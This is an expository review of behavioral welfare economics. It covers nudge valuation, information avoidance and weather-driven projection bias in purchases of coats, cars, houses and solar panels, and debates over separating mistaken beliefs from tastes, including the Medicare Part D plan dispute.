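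The soda drinker who overvalues soda by 30 cents a litre buys 30 litres too many and loses $4.50 a year. A label that corrected the whole mistake but caused her $1 worth of discomfort would be worth $3.50 to her. The table shows what she would pay for this label, depending on what she believes. In the last row, the label makes her uncomfortable without changing what she buys.

| What she believes | What she would pay | What the label is worth to her |
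|---|---|---|
| She makes no mistake | −$1.00 | +$3.50 |
| She overvalues soda by 10 cents, and the label will correct this | −$0.50 | +$3.50 |
| She overvalues soda by 30 cents, and the label will correct this | +$3.50 | +$3.50 |
| She overvalues soda by 30 cents, and the label will correct this, but it doesn't | +$3.50 | −$1.00 |

In the first two rows, willingness to pay is negative even though the benefit is positive. Being partly aware of the mistake raises willingness to pay only a little, because the loss grows with the square of the mistake. Someone who recognizes a third of her mistake expects only a ninth of the benefit, or 50 cents instead of $4.50. In the last row, willingness to pay overstates the benefit because she is too optimistic about the label. People who buy a gym membership to force themselves to exercise can make the same error.

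In all four rows, the drinker is right about the discomfort and wrong only about her mistake or about whether the label will correct it. Willingness to pay is therefore a more reliable measure of the feelings a nudge causes than of the value of better decisions. To deal with this, List and colleagues define a normative willingness to pay, which is what people would pay if they were aware of their mistakes. Researchers can't get this figure from a list of choices without first estimating the mistake by one of the other methods.

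Allcott and Kessler argue that the problem is smaller for energy reports, because people who have received several know what the reports are like and how they respond to them. But when recipients were asked how much four more reports would save them, the average and median answers were both well above $4.77, the true average saving in the first winter. People who expected to save a dollar more were willing to pay about 11 cents more. If that relationship is causal, overestimating the savings by $7 would raise willingness to pay by 77 cents, enough to account for the program's entire net gain. Allcott and Kessler treat this evidence cautiously because the answers varied widely and nobody was paid for accuracy.

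Experience also can't solve the problem for information that people need only once. A buyer who has just learned how much electricity a lightbulb uses can say whether the fact was useful, but has no reason to pay to hear it again. Allcott and Taubinsky asked what buyers would pay for the bulb itself, which doesn't measure whether they enjoyed or resented being told.

### Choosing not to know

Some people avoid information even when it is free and would change their decisions. Allcott and Kessler cite a 2013 study by Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey of people at high risk of Huntington disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder. Many of them don't get tested, even though people who know their status make very different life choices.

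One explanation is that they value hope. In a model by Brunnermeier and Parker, people in effect choose what to believe, weighing the pleasure of optimism against the harm from the worse decisions it leads to. Someone might lose $100 worth of hope by taking a test and gain $60 worth of better planning. Forcing the result on them would improve their beliefs and decisions but leave them $40 worse off.

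Whether this loss should count is partly a moral question and partly an empirical one. If welfare includes how people feel, we have no obvious reason to count the pleasure of a cold drink but ignore dread. Someone who thinks a good life requires facing the truth might give comforting illusions less weight, or none. Allcott and Kessler leave the question open but checked whether it mattered for energy reports. People who had been unpleasantly surprised by their first report, and so might have preferred to stay ignorant, were willing to pay about as much for more reports as everyone else.

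An analyst can count dread in full and still treat some refusals as mistakes, because people can misjudge what they are avoiding. They may expect the distress to last longer than it will, or underestimate how useful the information would be. If the better planning they valued at $60 were really worth $150, refusing the test would be a $50 mistake. Thunström raises a similar concern about calorie labels. People with low self-control may avoid the labels and miss the long-term benefits. The short-term valuations leave out those benefits, and someone who would pay at dinner to hide the calorie count might have paid that morning to see it.

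Avoidance can also reveal a burden on people that donation or sales figures don't show. Allcott and Kessler describe a 2012 study by DellaVigna, List and Malmendier, who measured whether people avoided door-to-door charity requests. Some people gave because of social pressure, and the researchers concluded that fundraising drives can reduce welfare even as they raise money. Thunström cites work by Damgaard and Gravert, who found that the psychological burden of donation reminders substantially affects whether the reminders do good overall. In these cases, people may understand the request and simply dislike being asked. Their wish to avoid it is then a preference, and the charity has to weigh that burden against the good the money does for others.

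## Weather, purchases and returns as evidence of projection bias

What people want can depend on when they choose, as with the calorie counts on menus. Economists can look for mistakes by comparing what people choose under different temporary conditions. If a condition barely affects what a product will be worth over its lifetime, it should have almost no effect on who buys it.

If people buy more coats, cars, houses or solar panels on days when the weather makes them most appealing, and later return more of what they bought on those days, the weather has probably misled them. The usual explanation is projection bias, the tendency to expect future tastes to resemble present ones more than they will.

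### Choosing next week's snack

*Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) starts from evidence that people know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how much. In a 1998 experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, office workers chose a snack that they would receive a week later, either right after lunch or late in the afternoon. The experimenters also varied the time of day when they asked. The table shows how many people chose an unhealthy snack, such as a chocolate bar, over fruit.

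| | Will be hungry when the snack arrives | Will be full when the snack arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

People sensibly allowed for how hungry they would be next week. But their hunger when choosing, which would have passed by then, also raised the share by 16 to 22 percentage points. Stronger cravings have a similar effect. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study in which heroin addicts chose between money and an extra dose of a substitute drug five days later. Those who chose just before receiving that day's dose valued the extra one almost twice as highly as those who chose just after.

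The model describes such a prediction as a weighted average:

predicted utility = (1 − α) × true future utility + α × utility the same thing would give in the present state

If α is 0, the person predicts correctly. If α is 1, they expect to feel forever as they do now. People buy according to these predictions, so the predictions determine their decision utility, while true future utility is the normative standard. To gauge the bias roughly, suppose people chose correctly when they were as hungry as they would be when eating the snack. Being full instead of hungry at that later time should then lower the share choosing an unhealthy snack by 52 percentage points, from 78% to 26%. Among hungry people who expected to be full, the share was 16 points too high, which is 31% of that difference. Among full people who expected to be hungry, it was 22 points too low, or 42%. These percentages aren't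 proper estimates of α, because shares of people are not utilities, but they suggest that the bias is partial and not negligible.

### A coat on a cold day

Suppose a woman will get 200 days of use from a winter coat. It is worth $1.30 to her on a freezing day and 30 cents on a mild one. One day in five is freezing, so the average is 50 cents a day and the coat is worth $100 in all. If she shops on a freezing day, an unbiased calculation changes very little. At most, she gets to wear the coat at once on a day when it is worth 80 cents more than usual. With an α of 0.4, she also projects part of the day's cold onto all the other days:

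overvaluation = α × days of use × (today's value − average value) = 0.4 × 200 × $0.80 = $64

On a cold day, a coat that is actually worth $100 to the buyer seems worth $164. Mullainathan and colleagues call this $64 error ε. On a mild day ε is −$16, so the coat seems worth $84.

Weather is a useful test because of the gap between 80 cents and $64, which depends on the product lasting a long time. As Busse, Pope and colleagues (2012) point out in *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, people who rent a car for a few days have good reason to choose a convertible when the sun is out, unlike people who will own the car for years.

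If the coat costs $120, the woman should never buy it. On any single day she will probably get this right, since only one day in five is freezing. But if she passes the shop on ten days with independent weather, there is an 89% chance that at least one is freezing. If the coat costs $90, so that she should buy it, a mild day only delays her. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that repeated chances to buy turn an error that could cause either too much or too little buying into a tendency to buy too much, provided that buying is harder to undo than not buying.

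Sellers can exploit this by selling customers something that lasts while they are enthusiastic. In a study of three New England health clubs by DellaVigna and Malmendier, members with a flat monthly fee ended up paying $17 a visit, although they could have paid $10 each time. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that new members project their enthusiasm onto the months ahead. DellaVigna and Malmendier blame weak self-control, and the attendance figures fit both explanations. Weather helps distinguish the two explanations because a cold morning changes how appealing a coat is without obviously changing anyone's self-control.

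### Coats that come back

Extra coat sales on cold days would not show that anyone had made a mistake. The cold may have reminded people that their old coat had a hole, or led them to buy a new one a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. Neither group has any particular reason to return the coat, but people who overvalued it because of the cold do have a reason once the weather is back to normal.

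In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) studied returns of cold-weather items ordered from a catalog. Customers were 3.95% more likely to return an item if the temperature was 30°F lower on the day they ordered it. Busse and colleagues give the same result as an increase of 0.57 percentage points, so the cold led to roughly one additional return for every 175 orders. Together, the two figures imply that customers normally returned about 14% of these items.

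That effect is small, but the bias may not be, because many people who regret a purchase keep it anyway, either because returning it is a nuisance or because they have grown attached to it. People also underestimate how attached they will become. In an experiment that Bushong (2025) describes in *Behavioral Economics*, a set of lecture slides, students predicted that they would sell a mug for $3.73 on average if they owned one. Once they owned it, they asked for $5.40. Customers who order a coat thinking they can always send it back may be making a second mistake of the same kind.

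Researchers also cannot read α directly from the return rate. An α of 0.4 with a cold-day premium of 80 cents produces the same overvaluation as an α of 0.8 with a premium of 40 cents. To separate them, researchers need to know how much a coat's usefulness depends on temperature and how costly returns are. Conlin and colleagues measured the bias by estimating a structural model, which is an explicit model of the customer's decisions.

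The weather can also bias the decision to return something. In the example, a woman who sensibly bought the coat for $90 may think it worth only $84 on a mild day and return it by mistake. When the weather changes someone's mind about a durable good, at least one of the two decisions was probably wrong, but an analyst needs to know the good's average value to tell which. The link between cold order days and returns does suggest that the order was the mistake, because it shows that people were more likely to return what they bought in unusual conditions.

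### Convertibles, snowstorms and swimming pools

People can buy a coat carelessly because it is cheap. To see whether they make the same mistake with a much more expensive purchase, Busse and colleagues studied more than 40 million sales of new and used vehicles at American dealerships between 2001 and 2008. They compared each area's weather with what was normal there for the time of year, since it is reasonable to prefer buying a convertible in April rather than October.

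When the temperature was 20°F above normal, convertibles' share of sales rose by 0.22 percentage points from a base of 2.6%, an increase of 8.5%. This happened in autumn as well as spring, even though someone who buys a convertible in November will soon face months too cold to drive with the roof down. Unusual warmth had no effect where the temperature was already above about 80°F. A snowstorm of around 10 inches raised the share of four-wheel drives by about 2 percentage points, from 33.5%, over the next two to three weeks. Buyers were also less likely to choose black cars in warm, sunny weather.

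The weather's effect on convertible sales doesn't seem to come only from buyers learning more from a test drive with the roof down on a warm day. Cloud cover also had a large effect, though clouds don't prevent anyone from trying the car, and people who had owned a convertible before, and so had less to learn, responded to the weather too. Busse and colleagues also found that changes in the timing of purchases couldn't account for the increase in convertible sales, or for most of the increase in four-wheel-drive sales. If the weather had only moved purchases forward by a few weeks, sales should have dipped afterwards by as much as they had risen.

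Because the records identify individual vehicles, the researchers could also track later trade-ins. Owners were more likely to trade in a vehicle quickly if they had bought it on a day with abnormal weather. A quick trade-in is like returning a coat, but it costs the owner more because a dealer doesn't refund the purchase price. As with coats, there can be other causes, such as a new job or a new baby, but unusually warm weather on the day of sale shouldn't make those more likely.

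Impatience is another possible explanation, since a very impatient buyer cares mostly about the first sunny drive. Busse and colleagues calculate that even strong impatience can't easily produce effects as large as the ones they found. House sales make it easier to separate impatience from projection bias, because American buyers typically agree to a purchase about two months before it closes. Someone who signs a contract in August for a house with a pool will probably move in around October and have to wait months for swimming weather.

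Busse and colleagues compared repeated sales of the same houses, using data on more than four million transactions. After adjusting for the general seasonal pattern in house prices, they found that a pool added 0.4 percentage points more to the price when a house went under contract in summer than in winter, or about $1,600 for a typical house with a pool. Central air conditioning also added more in summer. These seasonal differences are better evidence of a mistake than a rush to buy air conditioners during a heat wave would be, because a window unit bought in July gives relief that night, while a house buyer has to wait until the heat is over.

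The housing results don't entirely fit the theory. By the same reasoning, a fireplace should be worth more in winter, but the researchers found no seasonal change in its value. A pool full of blue water in August may also impress viewers more than the same pool covered in February, even if they can accurately predict how much they would enjoy it once they think about it.

### Sunshine and solar panels

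Weather affects how much money people expect to make from solar panels. A sunny month is almost no evidence of how much electricity a system will produce over 25 years, and the local climate is easy to look up.

*Sunspots That Matter* (Lamp, 2023) studied household solar installations in Germany between 2000 and 2013. Owners could sell their electricity at a price that the government fixed for 20 years, so the return depended mainly on sunshine, the fixed price and the cost of the system. Lamp's survey of installers showed that people usually decided 6 to 12 weeks before the panels were connected. When sunshine during those weeks was one standard deviation above normal, installations rose by about 4.7%. The number of large installations, which typically belong to firms, did not rise with sunshine.

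Part of such an increase could come from households that would have bought panels a little later anyway, but Lamp still found an effect in monthly totals, which shifts of a week or two wouldn't produce. Lamp found no sign that installers advertised more or cut prices in good weather, which could also have increased sales. Unusual sunshine during the main summer holidays did not lead to extra installations, even though installers seemed as active as usual, which suggests that the response came from customers.

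Liao (2016), in *Projection Bias in the Decision to Go Solar*, avoided the question of timing by looking at cancelled contracts in California. The records covered 154,655 household applications for a state rebate on systems that cost $35,000 on average, and customers eventually cancelled 12% of the applications. Cancellations rose by about 8%, or one percentage point, when solar radiation in the 113 days after the application was one standard deviation lower. The panels weren't installed yet, so customers couldn't be learning from their own electricity bills. The weather in those 113 days also didn't help predict how favorable the following year would be for solar power.

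Businesses and other organizations didn't seem to respond to the weather, possibly because they make formal calculations before they invest. Liao had only 8,730 applications from them, too few to establish the lack of response from their records alone. Comparing them with households suggests that they didn't respond, but only if seasonal patterns affect both groups in the same way.

Here too the weather could have acted through something other than the expected output of the panels. Hot weather raises electricity use, for instance, and might make panels seem more valuable because they save on bigger bills. When Liao estimated both effects together, the conditions for producing solar power clearly mattered, while there was no clear sign of an effect from the demand for heating and cooling. She concluded that customers mainly misjudged future weather and not their own future tastes. Loewenstein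 and colleagues assume the reverse, that people foresee the conditions and misjudge how they will feel about them, but they note that the two errors have much the same effect on behavior. (Which of them people make matters more when someone wants to correct it.)

Cancellations are an ambiguous sign of regret. In the catalog study, unusual weather came before the order, so the order was more likely to be the mistake. Liao's customers changed their minds after unusual weather, so the cancellation is at least as likely to be the mistake. Some of them had probably signed up because sunny weather made them too optimistic, and were right to cancel. The response to weather was stronger among customers who had signed after an unusually sunny month, which supports this reading. Others may have given up a good investment because of a cloudy spring. Most cancellations have nothing to do with the weather.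 *Exploring the Link Between Project Delays and Cancelation Rates* (2021) reports that larger American installers consider changes in customers' finances a more important cause than delays with permits and inspections. Only the part of the 12% cancellation rate that varies with the weather is evidence of bias.

Lamp cites estimates that solar panels in Germany earned between 5% and 12% a year. A household that bought them because of a sunny June may have reasoned badly and still gained, especially if it had been undervaluing distant savings. Correcting only its optimism about the sun could leave it worse off, just as removing a mistake can do harm in a market where high prices already discourage purchases.

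### Attention to the sun

In psychology and economics, salience is the tendency of a striking feature to get more weight than it deserves. After two weeks of sunshine, a homeowner may know that the weather will turn, yet think more about the income from solar panels than about their cost. This would lead to the same purchases and regrets as projection bias.

Lamp tried to distinguish projection bias from salience by checking whether only exceptional weather mattered. Small departures from the average also affected installations, which makes it unlikely that people were reacting only to news coverage or talk about a remarkable summer. But the response wasn't proportional to the sunshine, and it varied with how profitable panels were in the area. Lamp interprets this as evidence that both mechanisms were at work and doesn't claim to separate them. In *Weather and the Decision to Go Solar* (2020),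 the published version of the California study, Liao likewise names projection bias or salience as the most plausible explanation. The draft had named only projection bias.

The distinction matters less for measuring welfare than for choosing a remedy. Under either explanation, buyers give a passing condition too much weight, and the benchmark is what they would choose if they weighted it correctly. But a chart of average yearly sunshine should help a buyer who expects too much sun, while it may not help one who already knows the average and isn't thinking about it.

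### When the price of electricity jumps

The effects are much larger when the temporary condition is a price. During the European energy crisis of 2022 and 2023, electricity became far more expensive in some regions of Norway than in others. Filippini and Garnache (2026), in *Projection Bias in Durable Goods Investment*, compared municipalities on either side of this divide. Solar installations grew by 458% a year more where prices were high, and new solar capacity by 556%. The economists combined these results with a simple model of the investment and estimated that households put a weight of about 70% on current prices when judging long-run profitability.

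A jump in energy prices may last, whereas a cold day in a normal winter doesn't help predict later winters. In 2022 nobody could know the average price of electricity for the next 25 years. High prices also make panels more valuable from the day they start working, for as long as the prices continue. We therefore can't conclude that Norwegians misjudge electricity prices twice as badly as office workers misjudge snacks.

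Suppose electricity used to cost 1 krone a unit and now costs 3, and a household buys panels as if it will cost 2.40 in the long run. How biased the household is depends on what a well-informed person would have expected:

| Reasonable long-run forecast | Household's expectation | Excess weight on the current price |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 krone (the shock will pass) | 2.40 kroner | 70% |
| 2.00 kroner (half of the increase will last) | 2.40 kroner | 40% |
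| 2.40 kroner (most of the increase will last) | 2.40 kroner | 0% |

The same behavior is a serious mistake in the top row but not in the bottom one. A later fall in prices doesn't prove that people made a mistake, because a sensible forecast can turn out wrong. Filippini and Garnache call their evidence for projection bias suggestive. Their results show convincingly that current prices drive investment in solar panels, but weather is a better test of whether people rely too much on current conditions, because its long-run average is known.

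### Time to reconsider

A tax is a poor remedy for a mistake that changes with the weather. The woman in the example overvalues the coat by $64 on freezing days and undervalues it by $16 on mild ones. A tax large enough to stop her from buying on a freezing day would also deter people who shop on mild days and would get good use from the coat.

Another remedy is to give people time to change their minds. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that cooling-off laws, which let customers cancel certain purchases within a few days, can combat projection bias in this way. These laws also give sellers less reason to get customers excited in the shop, because a seller gains little from a sale that the customer will soon cancel at the seller's expense.

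The delay has to be long enough for conditions to change. California lets people cancel a solar contract freely within three days of signing, but a sunny spell can easily last longer than that, and the customers in Liao's study were still reacting to the weather weeks later. A longer period would let more people reconsider a contract they signed because of a sunny month, but it would also lead more people to cancel during cloudy weeks, even when the panels would have paid for themselves.

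## Telling tastes from beliefs, and whose preference the corrected one is

Cold days come to people who like coats and people who don't, which makes weather a useful source of evidence. Knowledge is different. People who study nutrition may have liked vegetables to begin with. When researchers compare informed buyers with uninformed ones, the difference in what they buy therefore has two possible sources:

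gap in purchases = effect of mistakes + effect of different tastes

If one household buys 30 litres more soda a year than a better-informed one, it may be misjudging soda, or it may like soda more, or both. Sales records show the difference but not how much of it comes from each cause. Researchers studying AI systems that infer people's goals from their behavior have proved a parallel theorem. To separate the two causes, an analyst needs something besides choices, such as survey answers, an experiment or an assumption about what people could reasonably want.

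### How a difference in taste passes for a mistake

Suppose the amount of soda people buy depends on what they know and how much they like it:

litres = constant − a × knowledge + c × liking + chance

An analyst who has no measure of liking, and relates litres to knowledge alone, will estimate in a large sample that each unit of knowledge reduces purchases by

a + c × d

where d is the average fall in liking that goes with one more unit of knowledge. Econometricians call the extra term, c × d, omitted-variable bias. It disappears if knowledgeable people like soda as much as everyone else, which is what unconfoundedness requires. If the analyst controls for income and age, the condition has to hold only among people of the same income and age. Surveying more people doesn't help, because a larger sample only makes the wrong answer more precise.

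In an invented example, people who know little about nutrition buy 100 litres of soda a year, and well-informed people of the same age and income buy 70. On a scale from 0 to 10, the uninformed group rates its liking for soda at 6.5 on average and the informed group at 5. Each point of liking adds 10 litres, so tastes explain 15 of the 30 litres, leaving 15 for mistakes. If purchases change by one litre for each cent of misjudgment, an analyst who ignored tastes would report a bias of 30 cents a litre and a yearly loss of $4.50. The true bias is 15 cents, and because the loss grows with the square of the bias, the true loss is $1.13.

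Asking people how much they like soda helps only as far as their answers are accurate. If the survey captured two thirds of the difference in liking, the analyst would remove 10 of the 15 litres and still put the bias at 20 cents, a third too high. The estimate can also be too low. If people enjoy soda more because they think it is harmless, an analyst who controls for enjoyment will count part of their mistake as taste.

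Researchers can't observe the tastes they failed to measure, but they can work out how much those tastes would have to differ between the two groups to explain the whole gap. In the example, the groups would have to differ by 3 points in liking. Readers can then judge whether a difference that large is plausible. Researchers can also judge this indirectly by dropping controls, as in the soda study, or by looking at products where expertise shouldn't matter, as in the brand study.

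### Why near-identical products don't settle it

Two brands of aspirin differ much less than soda and water do, so taste seems less likely to explain why people choose different ones. Allcott and colleagues accept that this makes the comparison between pharmacists and other shoppers look more convincing at first, but they point out that it still requires an assumption about tastes. If we knew that the brands were perfect substitutes, we could call every purchase of the more expensive one a mistake without looking at what pharmacists buy. Researchers use pharmacists' choices because they don't want to assume that the brands are identical. But if the brands may differ, people may care about the differences to different degrees, so researchers have to assume that pharmacists care about them as much as other shoppers do.

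This shows that studies of aspirin and of soda need the same kind of assumption. The assumption is riskier for soda, because a person can have many reasons to like cola, but only a few things, such as a coating or a familiar name, could make Bayer worth an extra $4.30.

Keane, Ketcham and colleagues (2019) point out in *Evaluating Consumers' Choices of Medicare Part D Plans* that researchers also have to know who the experts are, which gets harder as choices become more complicated. For instance, nobody knows which profession is expert at choosing health insurance.

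Keane and colleagues add that even someone who pays more for an identical product may be reasoning well. A shopper who can't tell whether two tablets are the same may sensibly take a high price or a well-known brand as a sign of quality. Her problem is missing information rather than poor reasoning, so she would still gain from learning that the tablets are the same.

### Ignorance that looks like caution

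The opposite error is to record a false belief as a taste. In *Health Insurance for “Humans”*, Handel and Kolstad (2013; journal version 2015) studied a large American employer whose staff chose between two health plans. Both covered the same doctors, hospitals and treatments. The comprehensive plan paid for all care within its network. The high-deductible plan gave a family $3,750 a year, but the family then had to pay the first $3,750 of its medical bills and 10% of the rest, until it had paid $6,250 in all. A family could therefore end up at most $3,750 better off or $2,500 worse off than under the comprehensive plan.

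Handel and Kolstad calculate that about 60% of employees would have done better with the high-deductible plan in 2011 if they had made typical use of its tax-free savings account, but only 11% chose it. Risk aversion, the standard explanation, could account for these choices alone only if the typical employee would refuse a coin toss that paid $1,000 for heads and lost more than $367 for tails, even though about half of the staff earned over $125,000 a year.

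Part of the explanation is that people tend to stay in the plan they already have. To look for other reasons, the researchers surveyed 4,500 employees and linked the 1,661 responses to the employees' choices and medical claims. About 20% of respondents wrongly believed that the comprehensive plan gave access to more doctors and treatments, and another 30% weren't sure. Both groups chose that plan more often than people who knew access was the same. On average, employees with the false belief gave up $2,267 more to be in the comprehensive plan than correctly informed colleagues did. Many people also expected the high-deductible plan to involve more paperwork.

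The table shows how the estimates change as the model includes more of these explanations. The last column is the average cost of the added risk if the employer put everyone in the high-deductible plan.

| What the model allows for | Largest loss the typical employee would accept for an even chance of $1,000 | Cost of the added risk, per employee |
|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion only | $367 | $511 |
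| Also staying in last year's plan | $812 | $148 |
| Also false beliefs and expected hassle | $913 | $62 |

The employer removed the comprehensive plan in 2013. Making people pay part of their bills exposes them to risk but discourages care of little value, so whether the change is worthwhile depends on how strongly people respond to the price of care. The model without the survey answers implies that the price elasticity must be at least 0.28, but including the answers lowers that threshold to 0.18, which is about what a well-known experiment by the RAND Corporation found. At that elasticity, an employer who mistook ignorance for caution would have kept a plan that the fuller model implies it should drop.

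Even with the survey, it isn't certain that ignorance caused people's choices, since someone who was always going to choose the comprehensive plan has little reason to learn about the other one. Handel and Kolstad examined this possibility and did not think it explained their findings. Expected hassle is also harder to classify than a false belief about doctors, because if the paperwork really takes hours, avoiding it is a legitimate preference. For the $62 figure, the researchers assumed that hassle no longer matters once people are enrolled, but they also tried assumptions that count it in full. Ignorance can also make people look reckless instead of cautious, for example in a workplace where employees overlook the gaps in a cheap plan.

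### The dispute over Medicare drug plans

Economists have argued for years over the same problem in a much larger market. Since 2006, older Americans have been able to buy subsidized prescription drug insurance from private companies through Medicare Part D. A typical buyer has had 40 to 50 plans to choose from. According to Keane and colleagues, the average enrollee could have saved $499 in 2006, and $328 in 2010, by buying the same drugs under another plan. Economists disagree about how much of this extra spending is a mistake.

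Abaluck and Gruber (2011), in *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly*, used pharmacy records to work out what each person would have paid under every available plan. They then estimated how much weight people gave to each feature of a plan:

value of plan = α × premium + β × expected pharmacy costs + risk + deductible and other terms + quality + unexplained part

A well-informed buyer should mind a dollar of premium as much as a dollar of expected costs at the pharmacy, so α should equal β. The buyer also shouldn't care about the deductible itself, since its effects on costs and risk are already in the formula. But people gave far more weight to premiums than to pharmacy costs, paid for plan features that didn't benefit them personally, and gave almost no weight to reducing risk. Abaluck and Gruber calculated that people would have been 27% better off if they had all chosen rationally.

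That figure relies on a particular formula for what people want. Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers (2016), in a comment on *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly*, asked whether any consistent preferences could explain each choice. A choice fails their test only if some other plan was at least as good in every relevant respect and better in at least one. They found that 79% of choices from 2006 to 2010 passed. But the result depends heavily on which respects are relevant. Keane and colleagues report that about 75% of people failed in 2006 when only cost and risk counted, and about 20% when the insurer's brand counted too.

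Abaluck and Gruber (2016), in a reply under the same title, object that such a test can hardly detect mistakes. A plan that costs thousands of dollars more than another passes the test if its quality rating is slightly better. In 2006, more than 5% of people could have saved over $1,000 by choosing differently. Even within a single brand, 38% of the people who could choose a plan that was worse on both cost and risk did so, compared with 46% if they had chosen at random.

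The two sides also disagree about how strong a taste would be needed to justify these choices. Suppose a woman chooses plan A. Plan B costs $10 less and carries slightly less risk, and plan C costs $300 less with the same risk as A. Ketcham and colleagues would record $10, the least that A's unmeasured qualities must be worth to her if she prefers it to at least one plan that looks better. Abaluck and Gruber answer that she also turned down C, so she must value something about A at $300 or more. The median buyer needs a taste worth $47 by the first method and $166 by the second. In their *Rejoinder to Abaluck and Gruber* (2016), Ketcham and colleagues reply that the larger figure can be too high if the value of quality depends on a plan's cost and risk. Still, it is hard to see how $10 could explain her choice of A over C.

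Most of the disagreement is about the unexplained part of the formula. If people choose a plan more often than its cost, risk and rating predict, they may know something good about it or be confused. The table shows Abaluck and Gruber's estimates for 2006, recalculated with complete government records.

| What the analyst counts as a real preference | Estimated loss, as a share of costs |
|---|---|
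| Cost, risk and quality rating | 19.6% |
| Also unexplained individual choices | 16.4% |
| Also the popularity of brands | 9.4% |

Ketcham and colleagues say that about two thirds of the loss reported in 2011 came from treating everything the researchers couldn't observe as a mistake. The share is about half when measured against the newer estimate of 19.6%. Abaluck and Gruber defend their approach by accounting for things a brand might stand for. They added measures of nearby pharmacies and of rules requiring an insurer's approval for a drug, and left out people who ordered drugs by mail. The estimated loss barely changed. They think brands attract people mainly through inattention and rules of thumb.

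Ketcham and colleagues have other reasons to doubt the model. In their estimates, people in and around Minnesota weighed premiums and pharmacy costs almost equally, while people in and around Massachusetts weighed premiums 12 times as heavily as pharmacy costs. They doubt that people in one region are so much worse at arithmetic. When they added plan characteristics that should have been irrelevant, the model implied that people would pay for those too. Abaluck and Gruber consider these effects small and say the irrelevant characteristics weren't truly random. Still, the model evidently picks up something besides the mistakes it is meant to measure.

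Keane and colleagues, who include two of the critics, take a middle position. They point out that fitting a single formula to everyone can make people look irrational even if each of them chooses rationally, because people want different things. Their model therefore contains a rational type, who treats all costs alike and ignores irrelevant terms, and confused types, who may not. It gives each person a probability of belonging to each type, which depends partly on age, dementia and depression. It treats the unexplained part of people's choices as taste if it is associated with a brand, and as error otherwise.

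On this basis, they find that the average loss from poor choices is small, but larger for people with dementia or depression. Offering fewer plans would help some people, harm others and bring only a small benefit on average. To calculate these losses, the researchers assume that confused people have the same true preferences as rational ones. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, since someone who learns they are developing Alzheimer's disease may have good reason to become more cautious.

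The least disputed estimate of the loss is the smallest, $134 a year, which Abaluck and Gruber find even when they treat brand preferences and everything unexplained as tastes. Their preferred assumptions give $272. The $138 difference depends on how researchers interpret the popularity of brands and other unexplained choices, and more data of the same kind won't resolve it, though asking people what they know might. In the survey data that Keane and colleagues use, only 56% of enrollees in 2006 understood that out-of-pocket costs differ between plans. In a 2016 study, *Estimating the Heterogeneous Welfare Effects of Choice Architecture*, Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers allow for misinformed buyers and calculate a range for the effects of a reform instead of a single number.

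### People who choose the same way in every setting

Some choices change with details that shouldn't matter, such as which option is the default. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show what researchers can learn from people whose choices don't change.

Take an invented company that randomly divides its new employees into two groups. In one group, people save for a pension only if they sign up, and 40% do. In the other, the company enrolls everyone who doesn't opt out, and 80% end up saving. If the default never pushes anyone in the opposite direction, 40% of employees would save under either rule, 20% would save under neither, and the remaining 40% go along with the default. Among the consistent employees, the share who prefer to save is

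40 / (40 + 20) = 67%

If some employees are contrarians who do the opposite of whatever the company suggests, researchers can no longer calculate the exact share of consistent employees who prefer to save. If 10% of employees are contrarians, for example, 30% would always save and 10% never would, which makes the share 75%. Depending on the number of contrarians, the same data are compatible with any share between 67% and 100%, so researchers can still conclude that most consistent employees prefer to save.

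The choices of people who follow the default don't show what they want, so the share of all employees who prefer to save could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. To narrow the range, Goldin and Reck need to know how preferences are related to sensitivity to the default. If low-paid employees are more likely both to follow the default and to need their money now, applying the 67% to everyone would overstate how many employees prefer to save. Researchers can compare people with the same pay, but they must then make the unconfoundedness assumption again, this time that consistent and inconsistent people with the same pay want the same things.

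People can also be consistently wrong. A shopper who wrongly believes that Bayer works better will buy it wherever it stands on the shelf. The method deals with the influence of the setting, but a false belief that people carry between settings will look like a preference.

### What each method has to assume

| Method | Main assumption | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert shoppers | Experts know the facts and want what other buyers want | Experts also choose differently where expertise is no help |
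| Professionals as clients | Professionals get the same service on the same terms | Colleagues give them extra care or lower prices |
| Knowledge tests and self-control surveys | People with the same measured tastes would buy the same amount if unbiased | Better measures of taste reduce the estimate |
| Information experiments | The facts remove the mistake and change nothing else | Buyers still have false beliefs, or stop noticing prices |
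| Willingness to pay for a nudge | People can predict how it will affect them | They value it differently once they have experienced it |
| Purchases driven by weather | The weather says almost nothing about lasting value | Unusual weather helps to predict later conditions |
| Consistent choosers | People swayed by the setting resemble similar people who are not | They choose differently from those people when they have to decide actively |

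Researchers can check some of these assumptions directly, for instance by asking buyers in an information experiment what they believe, but they can't directly check for unmeasured tastes. The best remedy is to apply two methods with different weaknesses to the same product. If teaching people about nutrition reduced soda purchases by as much as the survey method predicts, it would be hard to attribute both results to taste.

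Allcott and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Vargas-Garcia and others, which found that nutrition education had limited effects. This could mean that ignorance does little to increase soda drinking, in which case the survey estimate is too high. It could also mean that the lessons were incomplete or that people forgot them.

### Whether there is an unbiased self to find

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) raise an objection that better data would not answer. They argue that economists who correct choices for mistakes picture each person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. The agent has coherent preferences, but impulses and oversights in the shell distort how they are expressed. Economists then try to remove the distortions and recover what the agent wanted, which the critics call preference purification. Economists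 assume that this inner agent exists, but no psychological theory describes it or explains where its coherent preferences come from.

Their examples are choices that change for no good reason. In a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up. Others, who chose between a mug and money, valued the mug at $3.12. Being told you already own a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, so there has been a mistake, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. The students may have had no settled valuation for the experiment to distort.

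The same difficulty arises with the office workers who chose next week's snack. Loewenstein and colleagues think the choice should be judged by the hunger people will feel when they eat, and they treat the hunger people feel when choosing as a source of error. Infante and colleagues agree that the time of choosing shouldn't matter, but they deny that this settles whether the apple or the chocolate bar is the rational choice.

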